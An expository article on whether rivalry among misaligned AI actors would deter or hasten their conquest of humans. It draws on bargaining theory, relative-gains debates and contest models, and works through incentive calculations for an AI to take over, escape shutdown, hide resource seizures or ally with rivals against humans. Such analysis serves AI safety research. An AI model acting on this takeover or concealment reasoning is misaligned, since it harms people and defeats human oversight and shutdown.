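# Whether rivalry among AI systems would deter them from conquering humans or hasten it

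## Rival AI systems, human resources and the costs of war

Several powerful AI systems may one day exist side by side, each pursuing goals that its developers never intended. Suppose that two of them, A and B, are so evenly matched that neither could defeat the other. Each runs its own data centres and factories. Humans are weaker than either system, but they own power stations, chip plants, mines and farmland that both could use. Sending machines to seize the power stations would use up strength that A may need against B, so the rivalry gives A a reason to leave humans alone. But if A holds back, B may seize the stations and become the stronger of the two, which gives A a reason to take them first. Whether the rivalry would protect or endanger humans depends on which incentive is stronger, and that may vary with the conditions.

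A and B are AI actors. An AI actor is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that pursues its own goals and controls resources. "Goals" here describes what a system reliably does and doesn't imply that it is conscious. There may be far fewer actors than systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats millions of copies of one model as a single decision-maker if the copies share the same goals and can coordinate. In a multipolar balance, there are several AI actors and none can defeat all the others.

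Human holdings are the resources under human control that an AI actor could use, such as computing, energy, factories, land and labour. Conquest means taking control of humans or their resources by force or the threat of force, so an ultimatum that humans obey counts as conquest. Sidelining means that humans lose influence and resources without anyone attacking them.

### Why peace alone does not keep humans well off

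Even a lasting peace could go badly for humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, starts from the premise in bargaining theory that a deal guarantees each party only what it would get if talks broke down. For humans facing a much more capable AI, that can be less than they had before the AI existed.

In Mohseni's model, the two parties divide one unit of resources, and an AI with no concern for humans gives them a share only because their work raises its own output. Suppose such an AI could achieve 80% of its full output without human help. Human cooperation is then worth at most 20% of that output, and the AI will not give up more than 20% of the resources to keep it. If humans need 30% to live as well as they did before, no agreement can satisfy both sides. The AI can outbid humans for land, energy and materials, so it need not attack anybody.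 Mohseni compares humans in this position to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

Rivalry between AI actors helps humans only a little. If A and B compete for human partners, the competition raises what humans receive, but in Mohseni's model never above the value of what they supply. That value falls to zero as AI systems stop needing people. Humans can also defend their position by threatening to impose costs on an AI, but those costs have to grow as fast as the AI's output. Mohseni grants that an AI leaves humans no worse off if it can get what it wants without taking anything they have. This exception doesn't cover A and B, because both can use what humans hold.

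### The bargaining model of war

Conquest, unlike outbidding, involves fighting, which destroys things. The standard account of how that destruction shapes a conflict is the bargaining model of war. The political scientist Fearon (1995) set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why costly wars recur even though rational leaders should be able to find a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

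In Fearon's illustration, two people must split $100, either by agreement or by fighting. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30 in the bargaining. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting would, and those splits make up the bargaining range.

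Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources and the winner takes what remains. If a side wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d, then war is worth p(1 − d) to that side. With a 50% chance of victory and 20% destruction, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources to each side, so both do better than fighting under any division that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's general formula for the top of this range contains a slip and should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).) The range is always d wide, so there is more room for a deal when war is more destructive, and none if war destroys nothing.

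The odds of victory determine which divisions both sides will accept. If the first side's chance of winning drops to 30%, war is worth 0.24 to it and 0.56 to its opponent, so the acceptable divisions give it between 0.24 and 0.44. Peaceful shares thus follow military strength, as Baliga and Sjöström (2024) also note in *Causes of War*, their survey of the theory. The model describes peace between armed parties, and its terms can be harsh for the weaker one. If humans hand over their power stations because they expect to lose a war for them, they avoid the war but are still conquered.

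Fearon's result assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and that they can divide the prize finely or make up the difference with payments or concessions elsewhere. Fearon considers none of these assumptions especially restrictive, and the last looks easy to meet when the prize is computing time or electricity.

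Wars still happen, and Fearon traces wars between rational opponents mainly to two problems. One is private information. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them. Milder optimism is enough in Goldstein's version. If each side puts its own chances at 70%, each demands at least 0.56 of the whole, and the demands add up to 1.12. Rational opponents who shared all their evidence would agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if something stops them from sharing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese leaders knew far more about the quality of their army than the Russians did. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

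The other problem is that a promise to share resources may not be credible. Suppose two sides divide a new pot of resources in each of ten rounds, and the winner of a war in the first round controls all ten pots, each reduced by 20%. At even odds, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 pots to each side, while an even split in every round is worth 5, so both should prefer to split. But suppose one side's chance of victory will fall to 10% after the first round. Its rising opponent will then need to offer it only 0.08 of each pot, its expected gain from war. Even if the rising side gave away the entire first pot to avoid war, the declining side would end up with 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72 pots, far less than the 4 it can expect from attacking immediately. The rising side would willingly promise to keep splitting evenly, but it cannot bind itself to that promise, so the declining side attacks.

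A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind.

### Goldstein's application to AI and humanity

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, puts AI on one side of this model and humanity on the other. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason about what an opponent will do, and have roughly human-level power. The AI side needs no government and could be one agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union or corporation of different AIs acting under some agreement. Goldstein accepts that the model tends to predict peace but argues that war between AI and humanity is a serious possibility, because the conditions for a bargain would often be missing.

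The first problem is that humans and AIs would struggle to estimate their odds of winning a war. Benchmark scores do not translate into those odds, no war of this kind has been fought before, and developers have little insight into how a trained system will approach a task. Goldstein concedes that this uncertainty would not cause a war by itself, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way and agree on the odds. He therefore offers three reasons their estimates might differ. AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently, and each side has reason to bluff. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile servant, and anyone certain of a human victory has no reason to negotiate.

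Promises would also be hard to trust, because AI capabilities grow with computing and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems can help improve other AI systems. Humans would then be like the declining side in the ten-round example. Some of the terms in dispute would shift the balance of power further. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch, and humans would strengthen the party they are bargaining with if they let it improve itself.

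Goldstein's remaining worry is how far a war would spread once it began. Human armies have often kept wars limited by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coastline or the boundary between conventional and nuclear weapons, because each side expected the other to stop there too. This restraint depends on symmetry between the two sides, and an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own.

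Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and expanding trade that makes peace more valuable. Another is to give AI systems very different architectures, which might make it harder for them to act together against humans, much as a mob of twenty cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. In this argument, Goldstein does not consider what AIs might do to humans while competing with one another.

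The paper also notes that its argument does not apply to systems dramatically stronger than humans, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, leaving such systems little reason to bargain. If the AI side has a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys 2% of the resources, war is worth 93.1% of the total to it, so humans can get at most 6.9% in a peaceful settlement. As the AI side's chance of victory approaches certainty and the destruction approaches zero, the human share also approaches zero.

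How strong an AI would have to be to reach that point is debatable. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would have to be nearly omnipotent. It would need weapons that use almost none of its resources, leave the world's resources intact, and work too quickly for humans to destroy their own factories and fields in defeat. An attack also uses up resources that the AI could have devoted to other goals. They argue that a weaker AI would still lose a lot by fighting and would find trade worthwhile.

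### What a third party changes

All of the analysis above assumes only two sides, a single AI and humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a simplification, but suggest it may prove accurate if the first human-level AI crowds out investment in others. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also models one AI facing one human authority, and leaves open whether several misaligned AIs would join forces against humans or compete.

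The ant-hill comparison is weaker when both A and B are present, because A may be overwhelmingly stronger than humans but only as strong as B. A war against humans that would use almost none of A's resources without B could lead to heavy losses if B took the opportunity to attack. But third parties do not always make peace more likely. Baliga and Sjöström note that alliances can restrain an aggressor or help one. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that the presence of a third party can leave no settlement that all sides would accept, at least in disputes over policy rather than over the division of goods.

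In Saklakov's model, an AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance per step that humans will shut it down. If it stays under human control, it can expect about 50 units in total. If it takes over, which always succeeds in this model, it can expect 99 units minus its losses from the takeover. Taking over therefore gives the AI more reward whenever those losses are less than about 49 units.

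Saklakov's model has no rival AI, but one, B, can be added with invented figures. If A would lose 10 units in the takeover itself and B would inflict another 50 while A is occupied, the total of 60 exceeds the 49 that A would accept, so A holds back. But if B would seize the human holdings should A wait, and this cuts the expected value of waiting for A from 50 units to 20, the largest loss A would accept rises to 79. A then attacks, even though it still expects to lose 60. These figures count only what A itself ends up with, so they would differ for an actor that cares about relative gain, meaning its own gains compared with its rivals' over the same period.

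## What relative gains are and when they matter

Absolute gain, unlike relative gain, is what an actor gains compared with what it had before. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources and run a joint project that brings A 25 units and B 60. A's absolute gain is 25, while its relative gain is 25 − 60 = −35. A now has 125 units, but its share of the two actors' combined resources has fallen from 50% to 44%. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) notes that relative gains are harder to assess because they depend on what happens to somebody else.

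Relative-gains pressure is an actor's incentive to judge each action by its effect on the actor's standing against rivals. It differs from spite, the wish to see a rival worse off for its own sake, because it disappears if the rival has no way to use its resources against the actor. A spiteful actor would still accept a loss to damage that rival.

The pressure also doesn't require a zero-sum conflict, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A may have reason to refuse the joint project even though it makes both actors richer. Dividing a fixed stock of goods is zero-sum, as Miller (2024) notes of two states splitting a dollar in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Similarly, a power station that goes to A cannot go to B. But a war over the station could leave both actors poorer, so the rivalry as a whole is not zero-sum.

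An actor can care about relative gains without valuing rank for its own sake. An AI that wants only to run as many factories as possible would still have reason to watch a rival's growth if that rival might one day take its factories.

### Why states fear a rival's larger gain

These ideas come from the study of international relations, mainly from realism, a school of thought that starts from the premise that there is no authority above states. Kenneth Waltz gave realism its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). As Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumes that states want above all to survive. He deduces that they will try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because a lead makes survival more likely, though not certain.

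Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used the same reasoning against scholars who thought international institutions could get states to cooperate widely. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning each cares most about preventing others from improving their relative position. Such a state will reject an arrangement that offers it large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more.

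Grieco also expressed the idea as a formula. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the arrangement is worth V − k(W − V) to the state, where k measures its sensitivity to the gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to gains of 25 for A and 60 for its partner, the figures in the joint project above. With k = 0.7, the project is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to A, so A accepts. With k = 1, it is worth −10, so A refuses.

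Lieshout objected that the formula therefore permits deals that Grieco's verbal rule forbids. This seems to be a problem with the rule more than with the formula. Under the rule, A would have to refuse a gain of 100 if B would gain 101, and few states or AI systems would have reason to be so strict.

Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco compares a state's gain with its partner's but neglects what would happen to the state without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance that saves it, no matter how much more its ally gains. Likewise, A's prospects if it does nothing matter as much as its present standing, and they may be poor if B is about to grow.

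### Powell's explanation

In Grieco's model, k is part of what a state wants. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) instead traces concern about relative gains to the constraints that states face. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute gains, but they worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could use it to attack and come out ahead. If fighting is so destructive that no likely lead would make an attack worthwhile, the gap is harmless and they can cooperate.

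Invented figures for war illustrate how this could work in the joint project. Suppose B's lead of 160 units to 125 gives it a 68% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes whatever the war leaves intact. If war destroys 10% of the combined 285 units, attacking is worth 0.68 × 0.9 × 285 ≈ 174 to B, more than the 160 it already has. B therefore attacks, and A can expect to end up with only 82. Without the project, both would have stayed at 100, war would have been worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 200 = 90 to each, and neither would have attacked. A therefore does better to refuse the project and its gain of 25 units, even though A cares only about its own resources.

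If war destroys 30% instead, attacking is worth about 136 to B, less than the 160 it can keep in peace, so A can safely accept the project. Even in the 10% case, A might end up with more than its original 100 if the two sides bargain. B could demand 174 units or more in exchange for peace, which would leave A with between 82 and 111.

Miller compares Powell's approach to the way economists treat firms. A monopolist behaves differently from a firm with many competitors, but economists assume that both maximise profit and attribute the difference to the market. Powell similarly treats how much a state cares about relative gains as something to explain, for example by whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Miller adds that the usual teaching example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, doesn't work if one side can eliminate the other. In that game, each player does better by cheating,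 but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Repetition can sustain cooperation because a cheated player can retaliate in the next round, which is impossible if that player has been eliminated.

If Powell is right, an AI actor could have reason to care about relative gains even if its goals had nothing to do with other AI systems. It would be enough that rivals could profit from attacking it and that it planned far enough ahead to see the danger. Whether present systems show such concerns is an empirical question, covered in "Whether AI systems would act as rivals".

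### More than two rivals

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that seeking relative gains would reduce cooperation a good deal between two states, but less and less as the number of competitors grows.

Adding two more actors to the example shows why. C and D also have 100 units each and take no part in the joint project. A falls 35 units behind B but moves 25 ahead of both C and D. The average gain of A's three rivals is (60 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 20, so A's own gain of 25 is 5 above the average. Refusing is also riskier for A, because B could run the project with C instead.

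Grieco rejected this conclusion two years later in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the disputed assumptions. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

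In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) later challenged Snidal's result on different grounds, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now appear mostly when an old one breaks up. Each successor is smaller than the original state, so the same gain is a larger percentage for it. A gain of ten units is 10% for a state with 100 units but 20% for a successor with 50. Mosher showed that, on these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still prevent cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises. AI actors could multiply in a similar way if copies of one model came to pursue different goals.

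Snidal's result about cooperation applies only partly to conquest. A joint project moves A ahead of everyone who stays out of it. But a conquest that uses up more strength than it adds weakens A relative to B, C and D, and having more rivals doesn't offset that loss.

### From strength to the chance of winning

To work out how much such a loss would matter, one needs a rule that turns strength into a chance of victory. Economists call this a contest success function. The most common one gives A's chance of beating B as

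a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the formula to study how people compete for political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same kind of reasoning applies to battles, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns.

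Only the ratio of the two strengths matters in this formula, so 95 against 100 gives the same odds as 950 against 1,000. Equal strengths always give even odds. Each side's performance can be read as its strength multiplied by luck, with m determining how much luck matters. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) sets out this interpretation in detail. When m is close to zero, the contest is nearly a coin toss. As m rises, luck matters less, and at very high values the stronger side is practically certain to win.

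The 68% chance in the war example assumes m = 3. With m = 1, B's lead of 160 to 125 would give it only a 56% chance. Attacking would then leave B, on average, with the 160 units it already had minus the share that war destroys, so B could never expect to profit from it. A modest lead therefore makes attacking profitable only if contests are decisive enough.

### Comparing what a conquest adds with what it costs

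Now suppose A and B each have a strength of 100, and A considers conquering some human holdings. Let g be the usable strength the conquest adds and c the strength it uses up. Afterwards A has 100 + g − c, while B still has 100. The table shows A's chance of beating B when g is 10, for three values of c.

| Strength used up (c) | A's strength afterwards | Chance at m = 1 | Chance at m = 3 | Chance at m = 10 |
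|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95 | 48.7% | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 105 | 51.2% | 53.7% | 62.0% |

Higher decisiveness makes the conquest that weakens A worse for it and the one that strengthens A better, but whatever the value of m, A's chance rises if g is greater than c and falls if g is smaller. Rivalry makes a gain or loss of strength matter more, because A's survival may depend on it, but the existence of a rival does not determine whether conquest helps A.

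How much more a gain or loss of strength matters under rivalry depends on m. If A and B fight to the end and the winner takes everything, A can expect 0.5 × 200 = 100 units before any conquest, ignoring what the war destroys. With m = 3, the conquest that leaves A 5 units weaker reduces this to 0.462 × 195 ≈ 90, a loss of 10. The conquest that leaves A 5 units stronger raises it by about 10. At m = 1 the expected loss or gain is 5, and below that it is smaller, so rivalry magnifies the effect on A's expected resources only when m is above 1.

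Because g includes only gains that A can use against B, a conquest can bring a large absolute gain and still have a g close to zero. Farmland might be valuable to A for some later purpose but add nothing to its strength against B, and chip plants add little if A cannot supply them with materials and power. Likewise, c covers whatever A can no longer use against B, such as destroyed machines and spent energy.

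### How far the result depends on the formula

Hirshleifer doubted that the ratio of strengths always decides a contest. In the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. This may suit an open battlefield with full information. Hirshleifer thought it better to use the difference between the two strengths when the weaker side has places to hide or the winner gets tired and distracted. A's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a))), where k (unrelated to Grieco's k) has the same role as m.

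With k = 0.03, the difference formula gives A a 46.3% chance at a strength of 95 against 100, almost the same as the ratio formula with m = 3. At 995 against 1,000, the difference formula still gives 46.3%, but the ratio formula gives 49.6%. So if strength works by ratios, a conquest of fixed size matters less as the AI actors grow. Under both formulas, extra strength always improves A's chance, and the comparison of g with c is unaffected.

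The basic formula also fits a multipolar balance poorly, because it gives equal rivals an even chance of destroying each other, whereas in a balance an attack will most likely end with no winner. Jia and Skaperdas describe formulas that allow for a draw. One of them multiplies B's term in the denominator by a number greater than 1 when calculating A's chance of winning, and multiplies A's term by the same number when calculating B's. If that number is 9, two equal rivals each have a 10% chance of winning, and 80% of contests end in a draw. After the conquest that leaves A weaker than B, with m = 3, A's chance drops to 8.7% and B's rises to 11.5%. About 80% of contests still end in a draw, so the balance survives, but A is now more likely than B to be destroyed.

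Defenders may also have an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, show how to model such an advantage by giving the two sides' strengths different weights. If an attacker wins only 40% of the time against a defender of equal strength, then at m = 3, A's costly conquest would lower its chance of winning an attack on B from 40% to about 36% and raise B's chance of winning an attack on A to about 44%.

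There is little evidence about the value of m in real wars, and none that could determine it for a war between AI systems. Jia and Skaperdas found only a handful of attempts to estimate contest functions from battles. One of these concluded that the ratio formula fits European battles of the seventeenth century. Another, by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, used a database of battles since 1600 and found that numbers had remained important throughout. Increasing the attacker's numerical ratio by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, raised its chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while better leadership raised it by about 45. Military historians rated leadership knowing who had won, which may have inflated the leadership figure. Still, a count of machines or processors could be a poor measure of a and b if skill in using them matters as much as it seems to have in these battles.

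### What the simple model omits

The model compares A's strength before and after a conquest and ignores the time in between. In practice, A would lose most of c at the start, while g might arrive only after A had repaired the captured plants and put them to work. A also couldn't use forces against B while they were fighting humans. "Why conquering humans could weaken an AI against its rivals" examines this exposure window.

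The model also leaves out B's response, since it keeps B's strength at 100 throughout. B might attack while A is weak. B might also take whatever A leaves alone, and then conquest could be better for A than waiting even if c is greater than g. "Why an AI might seize human resources before its rivals do" works through this case.

The ratio formula can include more rivals as extra terms in the denominator. With three equal actors, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the conquest that weakens A relative to its rivals reduces A's chance to 30% at m = 3. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the formula assumes the outcome between any two parties depends only on their own strengths. It therefore can't represent C coming to A's aid, or waiting until A and B have worn each other down.

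The model also leaves out peaceful settlements. Each side's share in a settlement still depends on its strength, so, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, parties who expect to settle still arm themselves. A conquest that lowered A's chance of victory from 50% to 46.2% could therefore reduce its share in a later settlement with B, even if the two never fought. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that rivals who care a lot about the future may prefer to fight now, because a victory improves the winner's position for years, while a short-term settlement leaves the same opponent to bargain with again.

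## Why conquering humans could weaken an AI against its rivals

Machines that are busy seizing power stations cannot guard A's data centres, and B may choose that moment to attack. The argument that rivalry would protect humans starts from this danger and has four premises:

1. Conquest uses scarce resources.
2. A could use the same resources against its rivals.
3. The rivals would notice the diversion and could exploit it.
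4. A cares enough about its standing against them to hold back.

If all four are true, A leaves humans alone even if neither A nor B cares about them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that peace between two opponents is stable when each could destroy the other, and that strong imbalances between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker one. Humans are the weaker group here, and B's ability to hurt A protects them. They would lose that protection if B fell far behind.

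The opportunity cost of conquest is what A could have achieved with the resources it uses, above all against its rivals. It includes the machines and plants the fighting destroys, A's vulnerability while its forces are away, the growth A gives up, and the advantage a rival gains by staying out of the fight.

### What the fighting destroys

A loses machines in a conquest, and humans may destroy what A is trying to capture. Suppose the power stations would add 20 units to A's strength if A captured them intact, and capturing them uses up 10 units. Starting from 100, A would end at 110, which gives it a 57.1% chance of beating B at m = 3. (Every chance of victory in this section assumes m = 3 unless stated otherwise.) If the defenders destroy two-fifths of the stations, A gains only 12 units from them, ends at 102 and has a 51.5% chance. If they destroy half, A ends at 100, the strength it started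 with.

But a sufficiently capable AI might lose almost no strength, because it could break into the stations' control systems or persuade the operators to hand them over. If A used up only one unit of strength, its chance of beating B would fall from 50% to 49.2%, which would hardly deter it.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that destroying an opponent takes more resources the further it goes, because the survivors adapt and retaliate. It adds that companies and criminal gangs rarely spend resources on destroying each other if they could use them to find new markets. This is weak evidence, because company managers would go to prison for destroying a competitor's property, and gangs, which have less to fear from the law, do fight each other.

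The essay's better reply is that greater capability makes it easier to eliminate humans, but also easier to avoid them. An AI that could seize the electricity grid might also be able to invent a better way of collecting energy. If A can gain 20 units by using up 10 on conquest or 8 on building its own solar farms, it should build. Conquest is therefore not attractive just because it would take few resources, although that does remove most of the deterrent that comes from losses in battle. "How growing AI capability changes the costs and the gains" covers how much easier conquest might become.

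Even stealing from people who cannot resist takes resources. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers humans who produce only enough to live on, and notes that the energy, computing and attention an AI would need to rob them would be more useful elsewhere. The point applies only to people with little worth taking, which excludes the owners of power stations and chip plants.

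### The exposure window

Suppose A sends 30 of its 100 units to subdue humans while B stays at 100. If B attacks during the exposure window, while those units are away, A has to fight with 70, and its chance of winning is

70³ / (70³ + 100³) ≈ 25.5%

If B leaves A alone, A finishes the conquest, ends at 110 and has a 57.1% chance in any later war. Without the conquest, its chance would have been 50%. If q is the probability that B attacks during the window, the conquest improves A's prospects only if

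25.5q + 57.1(1 − q) > 50

which holds when q is below about 22%. A can therefore expect to gain strength, think an attack unlikely, and still be better off staying at home.

The limit depends heavily on how much A has to commit. In the table, A always ends at 110 if B holds off.

| Strength A commits | A's chance if B attacks | A's chance if B holds off | Conquest pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
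| 10 | 42.2% | 57.1% | 48% |
| 30 | 25.5% | 57.1% | 22% |
| 50 | 11.1% | 57.1% | 15% |

Decisiveness matters less. With 30 units committed, raising m from 1 to 10 raises the limit from about 21% to about 32%. The length of the window can matter more, because the chance that B attacks at some point grows with time. If B has a 5% chance of attacking each month, a conquest that keeps 30 units away for more than about five months is a bad bet.

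By sending forces against humans, A may give B a reason to attack that it did not have before. While the two are equal, a war is never worth more to B than the 100 units it already has. With 30 of A's units away, B's chance of winning rises to 74.5%, and attacking is worth 0.745 × 200 = 149 units, minus the share that the war destroys. That is more than 100 unless the war destroys about a third or more of everything.

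This assumes that all 30 units would have been useful against B, but machines built for occupying cities may be of little help in a contest between data centres. If only 10 of the 30 could have fought B, the limit on q rises to 48%. This objection matters less the further ahead A plans. In any given month, A's stock of machines is fixed, and it loses little by sending idle ones. Over several years, however, A chooses what to build, and it could put the energy and factory time for an occupation force into defences against B instead.

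A might also hide the conquest or finish it before B could react. But secrecy would have to be very good, because q only has to reach 22%. If there is a 50% chance that B notices in time and a 50% chance that it is then ready and willing to attack, q is 25%. A would find it hard to hide large seizures of power stations from a rival that buys electricity from the same grid. Controlling the people who run the stations would be easier to hide, so an AI that fears its rivals may be more likely to do that.

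*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the premise in another way. It argues against the proposal that humans could protect themselves by playing AIs with conflicting goals off against each other, because such AIs would ally against humans instead. If A and B have agreed to attack humans together, q might be close to zero. But A would have to trust B throughout the window, when B has the most to gain by breaking the agreement. "Rivals that divide human resources, and humans as allies" examines whether such deals could last.

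### Forgone growth

Even if B never attacks, A gives up whatever the resources it spends would have become. An AI actor can use computing and energy to build more of both. If its resources grow at a continuous rate r, then c units become c·e^(rT) after a time T. If the gain g arrives only at the end of that time, conquest beats investment only if g is greater than c·e^(rT), or equivalently if

g·e^(−rT) > c

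Suppose g = 20, c = 10 and the delay is one year. If resources double in a year, r is about 0.69 and e^(−rT) is one half. The gain is then worth 10 units at the start of the year, which equals the amount A uses for the conquest, so A has no advantage. The next table shows A's position against B at the end of the year for several rates of growth. B starts with 100 units and invests all of them, while A uses 10 units for the conquest and invests 90.

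| Growth over the year | A after the conquest | B | A's chance of beating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 100 | 57.1% |
| 30% | 137 | 130 | 53.9% |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 50.0% |
| 200% | 290 | 300 | 47.5% |

The gain g has to be twice as large for every doubling that A misses while waiting for it. If the gain took two years to arrive at this pace of doubling, a conquest that used up 10 units would have to bring in more than 40.

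The formula treats g as fixed, but human holdings may grow too. If they grow at a rate s until A can use them, the condition becomes g·e^((s − r)T) > c, and when s equals r the delay leaves A no worse off. Growth at the pace of today's world economy, about 3% a year, would raise the gain in the example only from 10 units to 10.3. The effect would be much larger if humans were also using AI to double their factories every year.

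A more serious problem is that A may need the human holdings to grow. Suppose A has run short of sites and electricity, so that its resources grow by only 20% a year, and the conquest would raise this to 30%. If A spends 10 units on the conquest, it has 117 units at the end of the first year, compared with 120 without the conquest. By the end of the second year it has 152 compared with 144, and the gap keeps widening. Forgone growth therefore strongly deters an AI actor only while it still has room to expand within what it owns.

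### Letting a rival do the fighting

B may get some of the benefits of A's conquest without fighting. Suppose A and B start with 100 units each, breaking human resistance uses up 15, and each can then pick up 10 units of undefended holdings. Together they gain 20 units and lose 15. But if A does all the fighting, it ends at 95 and B at 110, so A's chance of beating B falls to 39.2%, compared with 60.8% if B does the fighting. Each wants humans defeated but would rather the other did it, so both may wait.

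The same incentive appears in Saklakov's model, where escaping the risk of shutdown is worth 99 units minus the losses from the takeover. If A loses 20 units in a takeover that leaves humans unable to shut down any AI, A ends up with 79 units, while B gets about 99 without doing anything.

But A can often keep what it wins. If A captures a power station, B would have to fight A to get it. Waiting is attractive to B mainly when A's victory brings something that A cannot withhold from B, such as an end to humans shutting down AIs, or when it leaves A too weak to defend what it captured.

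A rival can also gain because people leave. Thompson models an AI that humans are too weak to punish but that has equally strong rivals nearby. In each period it can trade with humans, steal from them without restraint, or "skim", which means taking less. If it steals, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and never come back. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing in the first period, s what it gets in each later period once people have left, and T what it gets in every period by skimming. It does better to skim if

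δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values the next period relative to the present one. With invented values of S = 100, T = 60 and s = 40, skimming is better if δ is at least 0.67. Most AIs that plan ahead would meet that condition.

Thompson presents this result as good news for humans, and it is better for them than being robbed of everything. But the AI in this version of the model never trades, because Thompson assumes it always earns more by taking. Under the definitions used here, taking a share from people under the threat of force is still conquest, though a mild kind. The result also holds only if people can leave and the rival would take less from them.

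Thompson's AIs do not fight one another. If they did, flight would be more damaging, because the production A lost would strengthen B. If 10 units of production move from A to B, leaving A with 90 and B with 110, A's chance of winning a war falls to 35.4%. If the fighting had destroyed those 10 units instead, A's chance would have been 42.2%.

### The lag-attack-defense model

The exposure window deters A only if B might attack. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, analyses when AIs would attack each other and when they would focus on defence. It considers whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI or several.

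Their lag-attack-defense model has four parameters, all lengths of time. Takeoff time is how long a new AI needs before it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. Attack time and defence time are how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables any opponent that has not completed its defence, and fails against one that has.

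The model gives both AIs the same takeoff time, which therefore cancels out. The leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

In one of the paper's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the follower's takeoff ends 51 units after the leader's. The leader's attack comes 100 units after its own takeoff ends, one unit before the follower's defence is ready, so the leader wins. If both AIs had fewer resources and took 50% longer to attack or defend, but the lag between them stayed the same, the attack would come after 150 units. The follower's defence would be ready after 126, so both would survive.

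In the model, attacking is usually the better choice when there are only two AIs and both know which is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on computer security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. They also expect a failed attack to leave the attacker only somewhat worse off than doing nothing would. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and a failed attack 50. The leader should attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If other AIs would punish a failed attack so severely that it was worth 0, the chance would have to be above 60%.

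Uncertainty about rank makes attacking less attractive. In the example, the follower's attack would come on day 151, but the leader could have completed a defence on day 50. An AI that gives itself an even chance of being the leader therefore expects its attack to succeed at most half the time against an opponent that defends itself. If it is actually the follower, the leader could also strike while it is preparing its attack and has no defence. Being disabled is the worst outcome for any AI in the model, so defending is safer.

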